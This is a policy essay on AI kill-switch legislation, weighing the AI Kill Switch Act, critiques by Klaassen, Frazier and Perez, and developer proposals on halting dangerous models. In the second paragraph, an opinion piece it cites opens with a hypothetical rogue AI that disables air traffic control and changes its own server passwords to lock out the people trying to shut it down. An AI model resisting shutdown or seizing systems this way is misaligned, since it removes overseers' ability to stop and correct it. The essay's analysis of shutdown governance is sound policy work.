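In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which half of American adults favored pausing AI development, which may tempt legislators to act before answering these questions. The criticism fits California's recommendations well. It is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the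 official in charge and lists what companies must be able to shut off, but sets a poor standard for when a shutdown is justified.

Others object to having a switch at all. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article about the bill, begins with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out people trying to stop it. An order to the developer would then achieve nothing unless, as Perez recommends, the shutdown mechanism worked independently of the AI. Perez also warns that attackers could impersonate an official, because a system that obeys anyone who sounds convincing "can be commandeered as easily as halted". These are good reasons to verify every command, but weaker reasons to reject the bill. The bill would not let the government shut down a system directly; the company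 would carry out the order, and companies can already turn off the services they run.

Perez thinks the bill covers too few companies. An AI agent may depend on several firms, so he would let the supervising agency give emergency orders to companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to outside tools. Voluntary cooperation between such firms can be fragile. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from November 2008, a coalition of security firms and domain registries tried to contain it, but one participant recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Orders to a cloud company could cut off thousands of innocent customers, so Perez would require each order to identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to others.

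Perez also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization. These chips would make it much harder for a developer to ignore an order, but they would also undo the main benefit of putting an expiry date on a restriction, which is that the developer can go back to work if officials do nothing. An official could shut the developer down simply by not renewing the authorization, without giving a reason or issuing an order that a court could review. Such chips would be acceptable only if renewal were automatic unless an independent body had ordered a stop.

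Developers have also asked for a power to stop dangerous models. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to block their deployment, with protection against favoritism. In September he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and agreeing on checkpoints that developers would not pass until they met certain conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez observes that such plans address the pace of development but not how to stop a system that is already running.

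Amodei's concern about favoritism is reasonable whatever his motives, though a large developer's support for regulation doesn't prove that the regulation is good, since the developer may benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lawmakers could address the concern with a short amendment. The AI Kill Switch Act already requires the secretary to report to Congress on every order. The amendment could require that report to include the results of running the same test on comparable models within a day or two of the order, and to explain why any model that failed was still online.
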